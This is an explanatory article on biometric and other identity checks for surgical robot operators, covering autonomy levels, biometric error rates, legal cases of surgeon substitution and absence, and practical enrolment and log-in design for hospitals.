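# Biometric operator checks for surgical robots, and who is accountable when the machine acts

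## Surgical robots, their operators and what an identity check can show

A surgical robot holds instruments inside a patient's body and moves them under computer control. In most of the robots now in hospitals, the instruments follow the hands of a surgeon who sits at a console with a display, hand controllers and pedals. Engineers call this teleoperation. It is local if the console is in the operating room and remote if it is anywhere else. The best-known example is the da Vinci, from the US company Intuitive Surgical. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, reports that more than 60,000 surgeons have used it in more than 12 million procedures. Some other robots carry out a step themselves, such as milling bone for a knee implant, after a surgeon has approved a plan.

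In open surgery, everyone at the table can see who is holding the scalpel. In teleoperated surgery, a computer moves the instruments as directed by whoever holds the controls. One possible safeguard is a biometric check, which recognises a person by a bodily or behavioural trait such as a fingerprint, a face or a way of moving the controls. Such a check can show who is at the console, but not whether that person is competent, paying attention or right to approve what happens next.

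### From hand movement to instrument movement

*Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a guidance page from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists three main parts of a surgical robot: a console where the surgeon sits, a cart beside the patient, and a separate cart for supporting equipment such as the light source. The patient-side cart has three or four jointed arms, which hold the surgical instruments and an endoscope, a camera on a thin rod. On the da Vinci model described in *Robotic Surgery in Otolaryngology and Head and Neck Surgery*, the endoscope has two optical channels, one for each of the surgeon's eyes, so the surgeon sees the tissue in depth. The equipment cart usually also has a monitor for the assistant.

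The surgeon puts the thumb and index finger of each hand into adjustable loops on the hand controllers. Pinching them together works the instrument's jaws, as *Robotic assisted minimally invasive surgery* explains, and the same controllers steer the camera. A clutch pedal disconnects the hand controllers from the arms, so the surgeon can bring cramped hands back to a comfortable position while the instruments stay where they are.

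*Rate of Orientation Change as a New Metric* (2017) describes how a research version of the da Vinci turns the surgeon's hand movements into instrument movements. Sensors read the angle of every joint in the hand controller, and software uses those angles to calculate where the controller is and which way it points. The software scales the movement down so that three centimetres of hand travel become one centimetre at the instrument tip, and motors drive the patient-side arm towards the calculated position. Clinical systems also remove tremor. *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* describes a filter that removes hand movement faster than six cycles a second, and scaling of up to five to one.

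Much less information travels back to the operator. The research system gave its users no sense of force, only a slight twist in the controllers to help them keep hand and instrument aligned. Many current platforms still offer little direct force feedback, according to *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026), and surgeons judge how hard they are pulling by watching the tissue deform.

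Nothing in this chain depends on whose hands supply the joint angles. The arithmetic is the same for a professor of surgery and for a visitor who has wandered in. (The same readings are also the raw material for recognising an operator by movement, which researchers have tried mostly in laboratories.)

The surgeon does not work alone. Marano and colleagues describe bedside staff who attach the robot to the patient, exchange instruments, handle suction and stapling, deal with colliding arms and keep immediate access to the patient in case of bleeding or a fault. Anaesthetists and nurses also do their usual work. All these people provide an informal identity check because they can see who sits down at a console in the same room. They see less once the operation has begun. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) notes that moving the surgeon away from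 the bedside changes relations within the team, especially with closed consoles such as the da Vinci's. Remote teleoperation largely removes the informal check. Jacobs mentions a surgeon in London who removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than a thousand miles away.

### How much the robot does by itself

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy by analogy with the existing levels for self-driving cars. The important change comes between Levels 1 and 2, when the surgeon goes from controlling the robot continuously to acting at separate moments, to start a task, choose a plan or step in.

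In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this scale to the robots the FDA cleared for sale in the United States between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 distinct robots. The table gives Yang and colleagues' definition of each level, an example where one exists, and the number of robots Lee and colleagues placed at that level.

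| Level | Division of work | Example | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's command | da Vinci in ordinary teleoperation | Outside the count |
| 1, robot assistance | The robot guides or steadies; the surgeon keeps continuous control | Dental robot that constrains a drill in the clinician's hand | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot performs a specific task that the surgeon starts | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet after treatment planning | 4 |
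| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates a strategy; the surgeon selects or approves it | TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for joint surgery | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | Colonoscope robot in a training model (an experiment, and a disputable label) | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no human needed | None | 0 |

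The two groups disagree about the da Vinci. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at Level 0, even with motion scaling, because the robot still produces the movement the surgeon wanted. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for surgery without robotic equipment and put teleoperation at Level 1. So a buyer who reads "Level 1" in a brochure cannot tell from that alone whether the robot ever guides the surgeon's hand. The levels are clearer for dental implant robots. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* puts robots that only steady and constrain a handpiece at Level 1 and those that drill the site themselves under supervision at Level 2.

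Of the 49 robot models that Lee and colleagues counted, seven, or 14 per cent, reached Level 2 or 3, but that figure does not give their share of robotic operations. The three at Level 3 do narrow jobs: bone milling, prostate biopsy and harvesting hair follicles for transplant. Even so, the FDA's terminology does not suit them well. Its guidance page describes a robotically assisted device as "not actually a robot" because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control. That description suits the da Vinci but fits TSolution One poorly, since the machine mills the bone while the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool.

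The total has since grown. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, put the number of robotic systems with FDA marketing authorisation at more than 50 in December 2026 in *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety*, but did not break the number down by level. The workshop, which the FDA announced in *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), covered both autonomous and remotely operated devices. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still used Lee and colleagues' count and reported no Level 4 or 5 device in clinical use.

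Other recent writers place surgery higher on the scale. Jacobs states that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4". Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, assign Level 4 to lasers that reshape the cornea and to the robotic bone milling that Lee and colleagues put at Level 3, because the machine removes the tissue rather than the surgeon's hand. But Level 3 is the better reading for bone milling, because a Level 4 robot on Yang and colleagues' scale makes medical decisions, while a milling robot carries out a plan the surgeon has validated.

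*In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)* describes trials in which a robot inserted a colonoscope into a training model. The researchers rated a trial Level 4 if the robot finished without help and Level 3 if a person had to get it past a point where its software failed to reach a decision. The same robot therefore received two different autonomy levels, depending on how each attempt went. This is a reasonable way to score trials, but it is of little use to a hospital that has to decide in advance who must be standing by.

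A finer description works better for that purpose. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises an international technical report on medical equipment that splits autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. With TSolution One, the software generates a plan, the surgeon selects or revises it, the robot executes it, and the surgeon has to monitor the cutting. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* adds that a single autonomy label can hide who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable. Even the finer description leaves a gap, because all these definitions treat "the surgeon" as a role and assume that the right person is filling it properly.

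### Six questions inside "human in the loop"

People who design or regulate such machines often answer worries about safety by pointing to a human in the loop, an arrangement in which the machine cannot act, or cannot continue, without a person's command or approval. The phrase runs together six questions:

1. Is someone there?
2. Who is it?
3. Is that person permitted to do this procedure?
4. Are they attentive?
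5. Did they approve this action?
6. Was the approval sound?

Marano and colleagues make a similar separation when they ask how people and automated functions share permission, initiation, veto, handover, supervision, rescue and accountability. They offer their framework as a source of hypotheses and have not tested it. The six questions are narrower, and they matter here because different evidence bears on each.

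Presence detection senses that a person is at the console in a position to operate, without establishing who. *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification* (2023) used a simple form of it. A da Vinci research console was programmed to control the instruments, in this case virtual ones, only while the participant held down a pedal, which anyone could have pressed.

Authentication means checking that a person is who they claim to be. In a biometric check, the surgeon first enrols, and the system stores a template of their fingerprint, face or other trait. At each later check, software compares a fresh sample with the template and accepts the person if the similarity score passes a threshold. Two samples from one finger are never identical, so the comparison can give the wrong result. The false match rate is the share of comparisons with the wrong person that the check accepts, and the false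 non-match rate is the share of comparisons with the right person that it rejects.

Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers compare a surgeon's template with 10,000 samples from other people and the reader accepts five. Its false match rate is 0.05 per cent. If it also rejects 20 of 1,000 samples from the surgeon's finger, its false non-match rate is 2 per cent. The two rates have different denominators, and adding them together or quoting a single "accuracy" does not show which kind of error occurred. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

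Hospitals grant and record privileges, which allow a named surgeon to perform named procedures with a named device. The FDA does not accredit surgeons' training, but it advises hospitals to make sure that surgeons have proper training and credentials for these devices. It also warns that models differ in how they operate, so a record that lists "robotic surgery" without the model is not specific enough. A login system with access to these records can look up the privileges of the person it has just recognised. After a false match, it checks the wrong surgeon's privileges and may log the wrong name.

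The remaining questions are what is going on in the operator's mind and what the operator can see, and a biometric match is not evidence of either. Skilled movement is only weak evidence. Marano and colleagues point out that a surgeon can work smoothly and quickly while experiencing attentional tunnelling, which means focusing on one thing and missing the rest.

Gallbladder removal is a common operation for these robots and is often used for teaching. In a hypothetical case, an attending surgeon, the senior surgeon in charge, sits at one console and a trainee sits at another. *An introductory review of robotically assisted surgical systems* notes that the da Vinci can take two consoles. Control of the instruments can pass between them. Both surgeons logged in with a fingerprint. Forty minutes later, the trainee is controlling the instruments and is about to clip and cut the cystic duct, the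 short tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. The serious mistake would be to cut the main duct instead.

A pressed pedal shows that somebody is at the trainee's console. The fingerprint shows, within its error rates, that the trainee logged in there, but only a fresh check would reveal whether the trainee and the attending have since changed seats. The hospital's records, if the system can read them, show that the trainee may do this operation on this model under the attending's supervision. The fingerprint from forty minutes ago can't show whether the attending is now following every movement or has turned to answer the anaesthetist.

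An identity check also doesn't show whether the attending agreed to the cut. The attending may have said "go ahead", or the trainee may have taken silence for consent. If a robot placed the clip itself, as in recent experiments on pig organs, the surgeon might approve it by pressing a button. A system could log the press, and a fingerprint reader on the button could identify who made it. The log would then show who approved the clip and when, but not whether the tube on the screen was the cystic duct. The right surgeon, with the right privileges and full attention, could have mistaken the main bile duct for it and approved the cut.

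## Deciding what the check is meant to prevent

A hospital considering an operator check first has to decide which harms the check is meant to prevent. Someone other than the agreed surgeon might operate, the agreed surgeon might lack training, an outsider might interfere with a remote link, or the robot might break down. An identity check can help prevent some of these harms but is useless against others.

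*I Did It My Way*, by Bonaci, Alva and colleagues, introduced the operator signature, which recognises surgeons by how they move and press the controls. The paper names three ways a teleoperated procedure can fail: the robot breaks, the operator makes a mistake, or the communication link fails or is attacked. It does not list operator substitution, the harm that a biometric check is best suited to prevent.

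### Someone other than the agreed surgeon operates

David Antoon had robotic prostate surgery at the Cleveland Clinic in January 2008. According to the allegations summarised in *United States ex rel. Antoon v. Cleveland Clinic Foundation* (S.D. Ohio 2013), he had written on the consent form that only one named surgeon was authorised to operate. He never saw that surgeon in the operating room, and after complications he came to believe that someone else had operated. One hospital record, which Antoon did not receive until 2010, listed the surgeon as present for the critical portions of the operation. Another did not list that surgeon as the doctor.

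The allegation remains unproved. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, found that the clinic had failed to keep proper records but that the substitution claim was unsubstantiated. Neither the federal court nor Ohio's Supreme Court decided who had operated. The federal court took Antoon's account as true only to decide whether the fraud suit could go ahead, and dismissed it. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled five to one that his malpractice suit came too late under the state's four-year limit, according to Court News Ohio's *Court Rules Medical Malpractice Lawsuits Must Be Filed Within Four Years*.

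An identity check at the console would probably have affected this dispute more than the operation itself. If everyone who took the controls had logged in under their own name, the clinic could have produced a list of who operated and when. Preventing a substitution is harder. A colleague with privileges for the same procedure would pass a check against the hospital's list of approved surgeons, so the system would have to confirm that the person at the console is the one named on the patient's consent form. A single check at the start would also miss a change of operator ten minutes later.

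Bonaci and colleagues propose that recorded movements could serve a similar purpose after the event. If the movements differed completely from the named surgeon's usual pattern, that would be some evidence that someone else had operated. The researchers expect such evidence to be circumstantial and considered alongside other evidence.

### The surgeon leaves during the operation

Investigators have documented a different problem much more fully, in which the right surgeon starts the operation and then goes elsewhere. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $12.3 Million Settlement With Lenox Hill Hospital*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes one such case. In 2019 the hospital and its parent company, Northwell Health, agreed to pay $12.3 million to settle a federal fraud suit over the practice of the hospital's head of urology. Between 2013 and 2018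 he worked in two adjacent operating rooms with overlapping schedules. He generally did complex robotic operations in one while residents (doctors in specialist training) did endoscopic procedures in the other.

The hospital and its parent admitted that when the surgeon went next door to supervise, he would pause the robot and leave the patient with the anaesthetist, the operating-room staff and sometimes a resident. No other attending urologist was in the room, and he did not tell any other attending urologist when he would be away. He also did not routinely tell patients that their operations would overlap.

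Medicare's rules required a teaching surgeon to be present for all critical parts of a high-risk operation and immediately available for the rest. For endoscopic procedures, the surgeon had to be present from the instrument's insertion until its removal. The case concerned billing that broke such rules, so it is evidence that surgeons were absent, not that patients were injured.

This surgeon also overlapped operations regularly. *Federal prosecutors launch investigation of prominent surgeon who double-booked operations* reports that hospital data obtained by a newspaper's investigative team showed some overlap in about 70 per cent of roughly 2,200 operations between mid-2013 and mid-2016. In hundreds of cases, the overlap was complete.

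A log-in check would not have flagged any of this. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint-in-Intervention of the United States of America* states that the surgeon was the only one to operate the da Vinci console during the prostate removals, so his fingerprint would have matched at every log-in and again when he came back. Presence detection would have been more useful because it could have recorded each minute that the console stood empty while the patient was still on the table, but somebody would still have had to read the record and act on it. The hospital could have found the overlap without biometrics, since it had scheduled the two rooms itself. Nothing at the robot's console could have shown how much of the work next door the residents were doing alone.

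Overlapping operations also occur outside robotic surgery. Three Houston institutions agreed to pay $15 million over claims that they had billed for concurrent heart operations in breach of the teaching and consent rules, according to *Texas medical center institutions agree to pay $15M record settlement*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. The hospital involved called the claims allegations and said it admitted no liability, in a statement quoted in ABC7's *$15M settlement reached after doctors allegedly left heart surgeries*.

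### South Korea's answer: cameras

South Korea has dealt with substitution, known there as ghost surgery, by putting cameras in operating rooms. Public support for cameras surged after the 2016 case of Kwon Dae-hee, who died after an operation at a plastic surgery clinic in Seoul. Footage from the clinic's own operating-room cameras revealed the circumstances, according to Asia Economy's *Pre-Implementation Adjustments?*. *'Operating Room CCTV Installation Law' Passed by National Assembly* (Kum) reports that the National Assembly passed the camera law on 31 August 2021 by 135 votes to 24, with 24 abstentions. *Installation of CCTVs in Operating Rooms, How Should We Prepare?* (Kim, 2022) lists ghost surgery among the reasons for the law.

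South Korea's law on operating-room cameras took effect on 25 September 2023. In operating rooms where patients are anaesthetised or unconscious, the hospital must record if the patient or a guardian asks. Nation Thailand's *Surveillance cameras to be a must in South Korean hospital operating rooms* (2023) adds that hospitals must keep the video for at least 30 days and face a fine of up to 5 million won, then about $3,700, for breaking the rules. Doctors may refuse to record in some circumstances, such as when a delay would endanger the patient's life.

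Estimates of how often ghost surgery happens vary widely. The NZ Herald reported that the health ministry counted about 100 prosecuted cases in the five years before 2018, while the Korean Society of Plastic Surgeons estimated about 100,000 victims between 2008 and 2014. The figures measure different things over different years, so the true number could lie almost anywhere between them. Neither figure is about robotic surgery or gives a rate per operation.

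A camera covers more of the room than a console check does, which matters because the substitute may be standing at the operating table. In October 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court held that a hospital director committed fraud by having a device company's staff take part in surgery, hiding this and billing the national insurer. The court considered this fraud even if the staff only assisted, according to *의료기기 업자와 수술하고 요양급여 탄 의사… 대법 “사기죄”* in 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun, 2026).

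The director of Yonsei Sarang Hospital is on trial over similar allegations, which he denies. A former employee of a device supplier testified to drilling, hammering and assembling implant parts under a doctor's instruction, according to Bizhankook's *‘Proxy Surgery Allegations’ Yonsei Sarang Hospital Director Ko Yong-gon Gives Inconsistent Statements*. A biometric reader on a robot's console would not have checked anyone doing that kind of work. Robotic operations also depend on bedside staff, so a hospital worried about unlicensed assistants needs to identify those staff too.

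Cameras have their own weaknesses. The patient has to ask for the recording, and the hospital may erase it after a month. Antoon requested his full records 13 months after his operation, when footage kept only for the Korean minimum would have been gone. An entry in the medical record naming each person who took the controls could last as long as the rest of the file, but it would not show what anybody did. The Korean medical associations that opposed the law feared that recording would inhibit staff and encourage defensive medicine. Surgeons could raise the same objection to having their movements recorded all day.

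### The agreed surgeon lacks training

In February 2015, Stephen Pettitt, 69, became the first person in the UK to have robotic surgery on the mitral valve, which controls blood flow between two chambers of the heart. Eastern Eye reported that the team at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle damaged the wall between the heart's upper chambers during the operation. The surgeons had to finish with conventional open heart surgery, and Pettitt later died of multiple organ failure, according to the Oxford Times.

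The coroner, Karen Dilks, concluded that the patient died from complications of the operation and "in part, because the operation was undertaken with robotic assistance". The inquest heard that conventional surgery would have carried a 1 to 2 per cent risk of death, and that he would more likely than not have survived it. The BBC's *Newcastle robot surgery inquest* also reports that the lead surgeon had no one-to-one training on the da Vinci. According to Eastern Eye, the surgeon had reportedly turned down a chance to train on it.

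The hospital had brought in two proctors, experts who advise a team during a new procedure. Both left before the operation ended. Even if they had stayed, they could not have taken over, because they were not registered with the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the UK.

At Newcastle, a fingerprint, a face scan or a continuous check of hand movements would only have confirmed that the intended surgeon was leading the operation. Linking the log-in to training records could in principle have stopped the operation, but only if the hospital had already set out what training it required. Dilks found an "absence of any benchmark" for training on new treatments.

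The same applies to the proctors. A console could stay locked until an expert signed in, and could sound an alert if the expert left. At the Freeman, an alert might usefully have made the team stop and reconsider, but it would not have put a surgeon in the room who was both expert in the robot and licensed to take over. A hospital would have to arrange that before the patient arrived.

Dilks told the hospital's trust to adopt a policy on proctors. She sent her formal report to the Royal College of Surgeons of England, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Stephen Pettitt* (2019). The trust apologised, stopped its robotic heart programme and dismissed the surgeon.

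Bonaci and colleagues describe an Arizona training dispute, *Mohler v. St. Luke's Medical Center* (2008), in which a patient alleged that a surgeon had perforated his small intestine during a robotic gallbladder removal. He sued the hospital for failing to check properly that the surgeon was qualified to use the robot. An appeals court found that there was a real question to decide and reversed a judgment in the hospital's favour. If the allegation was right, a log-in system connected to the hospital's privileges would not have helped, because the mistake was in granting the privileges.

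### An outsider interferes with a remote link

When the console and the patient are in the same building, an intruder has to get past the staff. A remote operation adds a network, through which somebody far away could disrupt the surgeon's commands or take control. The first transatlantic operation, in 2001, ran over a dedicated line between New York and Strasbourg. Bonaci and colleagues expected later systems to mix private, public and temporary networks, which are harder to control from end to end.

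In October 2026 Kang Seok-ho, a urologist in Seoul, operated on a pig about 870 kilometres away in Shanghai, using the Toumai robot from the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot. Kang said that questions about law, payment and data security remained open (Jung, 2026, *Korean doctor operates remotely from Seoul on pig in Shanghai*).

The evidence that interference is possible comes from the laboratory. In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington, including members of the operator-signature group, disrupted the Raven II, a research robot. Their work does not show how vulnerable today's commercial robots are, or how often anyone tries to attack one.

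A biometric check at the console helps against one version of this threat, in which an outsider obtains a surgeon's password and logs in from a remote console. It does little if someone interferes with the connection between the console and the robot after the real surgeon has logged in. The fingerprint match would still be correct, but the commands reaching the robot might no longer be the surgeon's. The main defence in that case is to secure the connection so that the equipment at each end can verify where messages come from and whether anyone has altered them.

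Continuous authentication might add a second line of defence. Bonaci and colleagues propose software that predicts the surgeon's movements and commands, compares the prediction with measurements at both the console and the robot, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It is uncertain whether the software could tell an attack from a bad connection. Delays and lost data were already critical to performance in earlier field trials, one of which controlled a Raven robot in the Mojave Desert partly through a drone. Bonaci and colleagues accept that the state of the network and of the robot will affect the surgeon's signature. The software may therefore mistake a surgeon who slows down because the picture is lagging for someone else.

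### The robot malfunctions

An identity check cannot stop a robot from breaking. At Bryn Mawr Hospital, a surgical robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation, and the surgeon continued with hand-held keyhole instruments. The patient later had heavy bleeding into the urine and sued the hospital and Intuitive Surgical. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2010 because he had no evidence from which a jury could infer that the malfunction had caused the injury. Bonaci and colleagues describe this case and a New York suit in which the patient's side learned of about 21 service calls to the robot before the operation. The company's field engineer had worked on the robot as recently as six days before the operation. Such a service record is a reason to ask for a robot's maintenance history, though it does not prove that a fault harmed anyone.

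The Bryn Mawr case was decided on causation, and the difficulty of establishing causation also limits the usefulness of adverse-event reports to the FDA, which Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed in a 2016 study. A report can describe a device problem and an injury in the same operation without showing that one caused the other. The reporting system also does not check whether the person at the controls was the person who should have been there.

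Continuous monitoring could still help investigators after a partial failure. The robot's log may record when the fault began, but not when the surgeon noticed it. Bonaci and colleagues expect a surgeon who notices a fault to slow down, press less hard or avoid certain positions, which would alter the operator signature. But the check would then be most likely to reject the right surgeon while they were coping with a damaged robot, which is a bad moment to interrupt.

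### Which harms justify a check

In the robotic cases where the evidence shows who was at the controls, including the death in Newcastle and the paused operations in New York, it was the authorised surgeon. These cases support the view that most recorded harm happens with the right person at the console, but there are too few to establish a proportion. The sample is also skewed, because poor training tends to come out at an inquest, while substitution is hard to detect when nobody records who took the controls, as Antoon's case illustrates.

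Training requirements and rules on who must stay in the room will probably prevent more injuries than a fingerprint reader. The better reasons to buy the reader are to hold the hospital to what the patient agreed to and to keep a reliable record of who operated.

| Harm | Known frequency | Would a log-in check help? | Would continuous authentication help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the agreed surgeon operates | Unknown for robots. For all surgery in South Korea: about 100 prosecuted cases in five years, against an estimate of 100,000 victims in 2008–2014 | Yes, if it compares the operator with the name on the consent form | Yes, for a change of operator after log-in |
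| The agreed surgeon leaves | No general rate. One New York surgeon's operations overlapped in about 70 per cent of cases | No | Only by recording the absence, which simple presence detection can also do |
| The agreed surgeon lacks training | Unknown | Only if the hospital has set a training requirement and linked it to log-in | No |
| An outsider logs in at a remote console | Unknown | Yes | Yes, if the outsider takes over after log-in |
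| An outsider interferes with the link | Unknown; shown on a research robot | No | Possibly; unproven |
| The robot malfunctions | Uncertain; reports do not establish cause | No | No, though the data may help an investigation |

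## Verifying the surgeon before the operation

To make sure the surgeon named on the consent form is the one who operates, a hospital has to match the person at the console to that name. The hospital enrols the surgeon well before the operation. On the day, the surgeon logs in at the console, and a person or software checks whether the surgeon has privileges for this procedure on this model of robot. The team then confirms who is operating when it pauses before the first incision. If the surgeon is in another building, the two sites also have to make sure the console is connected to the right robot.

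Some of these steps exist in current products. Others exist only in guidelines, or in studies that identified patients rather than surgeons.

### Enrolment

If an administrator links the wrong person's fingerprint to a surgeon's account, the scanner will keep accepting that person, and the log will show a match each time. So someone has to check the surgeon's identity in person before taking the fingerprint.

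*Clinical Study of Using Biometrics to Identify Patient and Procedure* (Sohn, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes how radiotherapy and breast surgery patients were enrolled in a fingerprint system. Staff took a photograph, entered the patient's name and date of birth, and scanned at least two fingers. Software scored the quality of each print and rejected any below 80 per cent, although a score above 50 is usually considered good. In preliminary tests at that setting, the system never rejected a genuine print. A hospital enrolling surgeons could use the same strict quality limit and store a second fingerprint in case a surgeon cuts the first finger.

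Accounts on robot simulators require much less. The University of Washington's *WISH SimNow Access* tells trainees to create an account with a hospital email address, then log in with a username and a four-digit PIN. UCSF's *Intro to Robotic Surgery Simulation* gives everyone the same default username and PIN for an older simulator. Sharing an account does no harm in a simulation, but on a console that controls real instruments, the log could not show who operated.

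### Logging in to a da Vinci

Log-in methods rely on something the user knows (such as a PIN), something the user has (such as a badge or phone), or a biometric trait. Suleski, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *A review of multi-factor authentication in the Internet of Healthcare Things*, explain that multi-factor authentication combines at least two of these kinds. A password and a PIN do not qualify, because the user knows both.

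According to Intuitive, surgeons log in to the da Vinci console with the same credentials they use for My Intuitive, an app that shows them data from their cases. Intuitive's *Surgeon Ergonomics* describes how logging in can also bring up a surgeon's stored comfort settings. This gives surgeons a small personal reason to use their own accounts, because a colleague's settings may put the viewer at the wrong height.

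On the da Vinci X and Xi, the case record lists a primary surgeon. Intuitive's *Software Update* describes how to change that name during a case with several surgeons. After the primary surgeon logs in and then out, a second surgeon logs in, selects "Edit Surgeon" and picks their own name from a list. Only one surgeon can be logged in to a console at a time, but any number can log in during a case.

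The instructions don't mention approval by the first surgeon or comparison with the patient's consent form. "Primary surgeon" is therefore a label that surgeons enter themselves, and a hospital should not treat it as proof of who did most of the operation. The log-in list is better evidence, but it omits anyone who takes over without logging in.

In May, Intuitive (2026) announced a different log-in method for the newer da Vinci 5, in which surgeons tap their phones at the console, with multi-factor authentication. The company planned to introduce it gradually in the United States from June, and its product page now lists it as a feature. Neither description specifies the factors or mentions a fingerprint, face or other biometric.

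There is no evidence that any marketed surgical robot requires a biometric check, but the available evidence covers only Intuitive's machines, and other makes may require one. Anyone buying another make should ask the manufacturer whether the console will start without a biometric check.

### Badge, fingerprint, face, iris or palm

The best available benchmark for accuracy is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for government systems rather than operating rooms. It requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5 per cent. The earlier limit on false matches was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

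A fingerprint reader that accepted five wrong people in 10,000 comparisons would exceed the limit on false matches. A reader must also meet this limit for every demographic group, including by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. A supplier's average across all users is not enough, because a low average can hide a high false match rate for some of the hospital's surgeons.

NIST does not allow a biometric to be used alone. The user must also present a physical item, such as a badge or a phone, and must always have a non-biometric alternative. One reason is that the false match rate covers only people who make no effort to deceive the sensor, not someone who holds up a photograph of the surgeon or uses a copy of a fingerprint lifted from a coffee cup.

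Using a badge also reduces accidental matches. Suppose a hospital has enrolled 200 surgeons and its reader just meets the 1 in 10,000 limit on false matches. If a stranger scans a finger and the software searches all 200 templates, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, assuming the comparisons are independent. If the stranger must first present a particular surgeon's badge, the software makes only one comparison and the chance falls to 0.01 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask whether a reader confirms a claimed identity or searches the whole staff list.

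Gloves and masks complicate the choice of biometric. A surgeon at a da Vinci console does not touch the patient or the sterile instruments, and normally wears a mask but no sterile gloves. A surgeon at the operating table, as with a robot that mills bone, is gowned and gloved and would contaminate a glove by touching an ordinary reader.

No available trial compares these methods head-to-head in an operating room, so the comparison below is based on what each biometric reader must touch or have in view.

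| Method | Gloves and sterility | Mask | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge and PIN | Usable with gloves, but a sterile user needs a covered keypad or a touch-free reader | No effect | A colleague can borrow both |
| Fingerprint | Needs a bare fingertip; contact with the sensor breaks sterility | No effect | Wet or damaged skin; prints left on objects can be copied |
| Face | No contact, so gloves do not matter | Hides the nose and mouth; a cap and eyewear hide more | Photographs are easy to obtain |
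| Iris | No contact, so gloves do not matter | Leaves the eyes visible | Eyewear and reflections; the camera needs a clear, close view |
| Palm vein | Can work without contact, but the reader needs to see the veins through bare skin | No effect | A gloved user would probably have to remove the glove |

NIST requires face systems to detect spoofs such as photographs, and recommends the same for fingerprint and iris systems. It has no equivalent rule for palm vein systems, so a hospital would have to ask for test results itself. NIST forbids voice comparison.

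A badge or phone combined with a fingerprint looks like the most practical choice for a console in the operating room, because the surgeon's hands are usually bare and the mask can stay on. Iris recognition would suit a closed console, where the surgeon already looks into a viewer with both eyes, but it would need a camera in or near the viewer. The simplest option for a surgeon who has to be sterile is to do the check before scrubbing, but somebody else could take over in the several minutes between the check and the operation.

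A 5 per cent false non-match rate would mean rejecting the right surgeon in one attempt in 20, which would be noticeable in daily use. If attempts were independent, two in a row would fail once in 400 log-ins. But a surgeon with a cut finger may fail every time, and the hospital has to decide in advance what to do in that case.

### Looking up privileges

The hospital, not Intuitive, decides which privileges a surgeon has, as Baptist Health tells its patients, and the robot may have no access to that information. According to an undated Intuitive form for connecting a da Vinci to a hospital network, the system neither communicates with the hospital's internal resources nor needs access to them. It connects to Intuitive's servers instead. If this is still true of current models, a console cannot check a surgeon's privileges in the hospital's records, and a successful log-in shows only that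 the account is valid.

A hospital can make the comparison in its own scheduling software instead. The software would have to check that the surgeon's privileges cover the procedure and the robot model, that they have not expired, and that any condition, such as supervision by a senior colleague, is met. If a surgeon has privileges to remove gallbladders only on a da Vinci Xi, moving the case to a room with a da Vinci 5 should trigger a warning. It makes sense to run this check at booking, while there is still time to find another surgeon, and again on the morning of the operation to catch late changes.

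The software should also check the surgeon's identity against the name on the consent form. If a colleague has to step in, staff will then find out before the anaesthetic, while they can still ask the patient about the change.

None of this works without a written standard to check against, which the Freeman Hospital lacked. The console would also need a link to the hospital's software for the log-in to enforce the result. Otherwise a nurse has to read the result from a screen and stop the surgeon from starting.

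### The pause before the first incision

Since July 2004, hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, a US body, have had to follow a protocol to prevent operations on the wrong patient or body part. It includes a "time out", in which the team checks the patient, procedure, site and position, and makes sure that any implants and special equipment are available. Sohn and colleagues' list of these checks does not include the surgeon's identity.

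A hospital could add a spoken identity check to the pause before surgery at almost no cost. A nurse would read the surgeon's name from the consent form and ask the person about to operate to confirm that it is theirs. In robotic surgery, the surgeon may be at the bedside during the pause and sit down at the console only after the robot's arms are in place. A second, shorter confirmation at that point would connect the spoken name to the account on the console.

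Sohn and colleagues tried to support the pause with fingerprints. Staff scanned each patient's fingers at the entrance to the operating room to open the correct record. A monitor then showed a live picture of the patient beside a sketch on which the surgeon had marked the site. The same screen could show a photograph of the agreed surgeon, but the researchers did not test that.

The error rate calculated for their two-finger method rests on assumptions that daily practice doesn't always meet. The researchers allowed one false match in 1,000 for the first finger and one in 100 million for the second, and multiplied the two to get one in 100 billion. This assumes that the errors are independent and that staff scan both fingers. In the trial, with 143 radiotherapy patients, staff skipped the second scan in 40 of 1,311 identifications. The researchers reported no false matches and suggested that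 poor training early in the study explained the missing scans.

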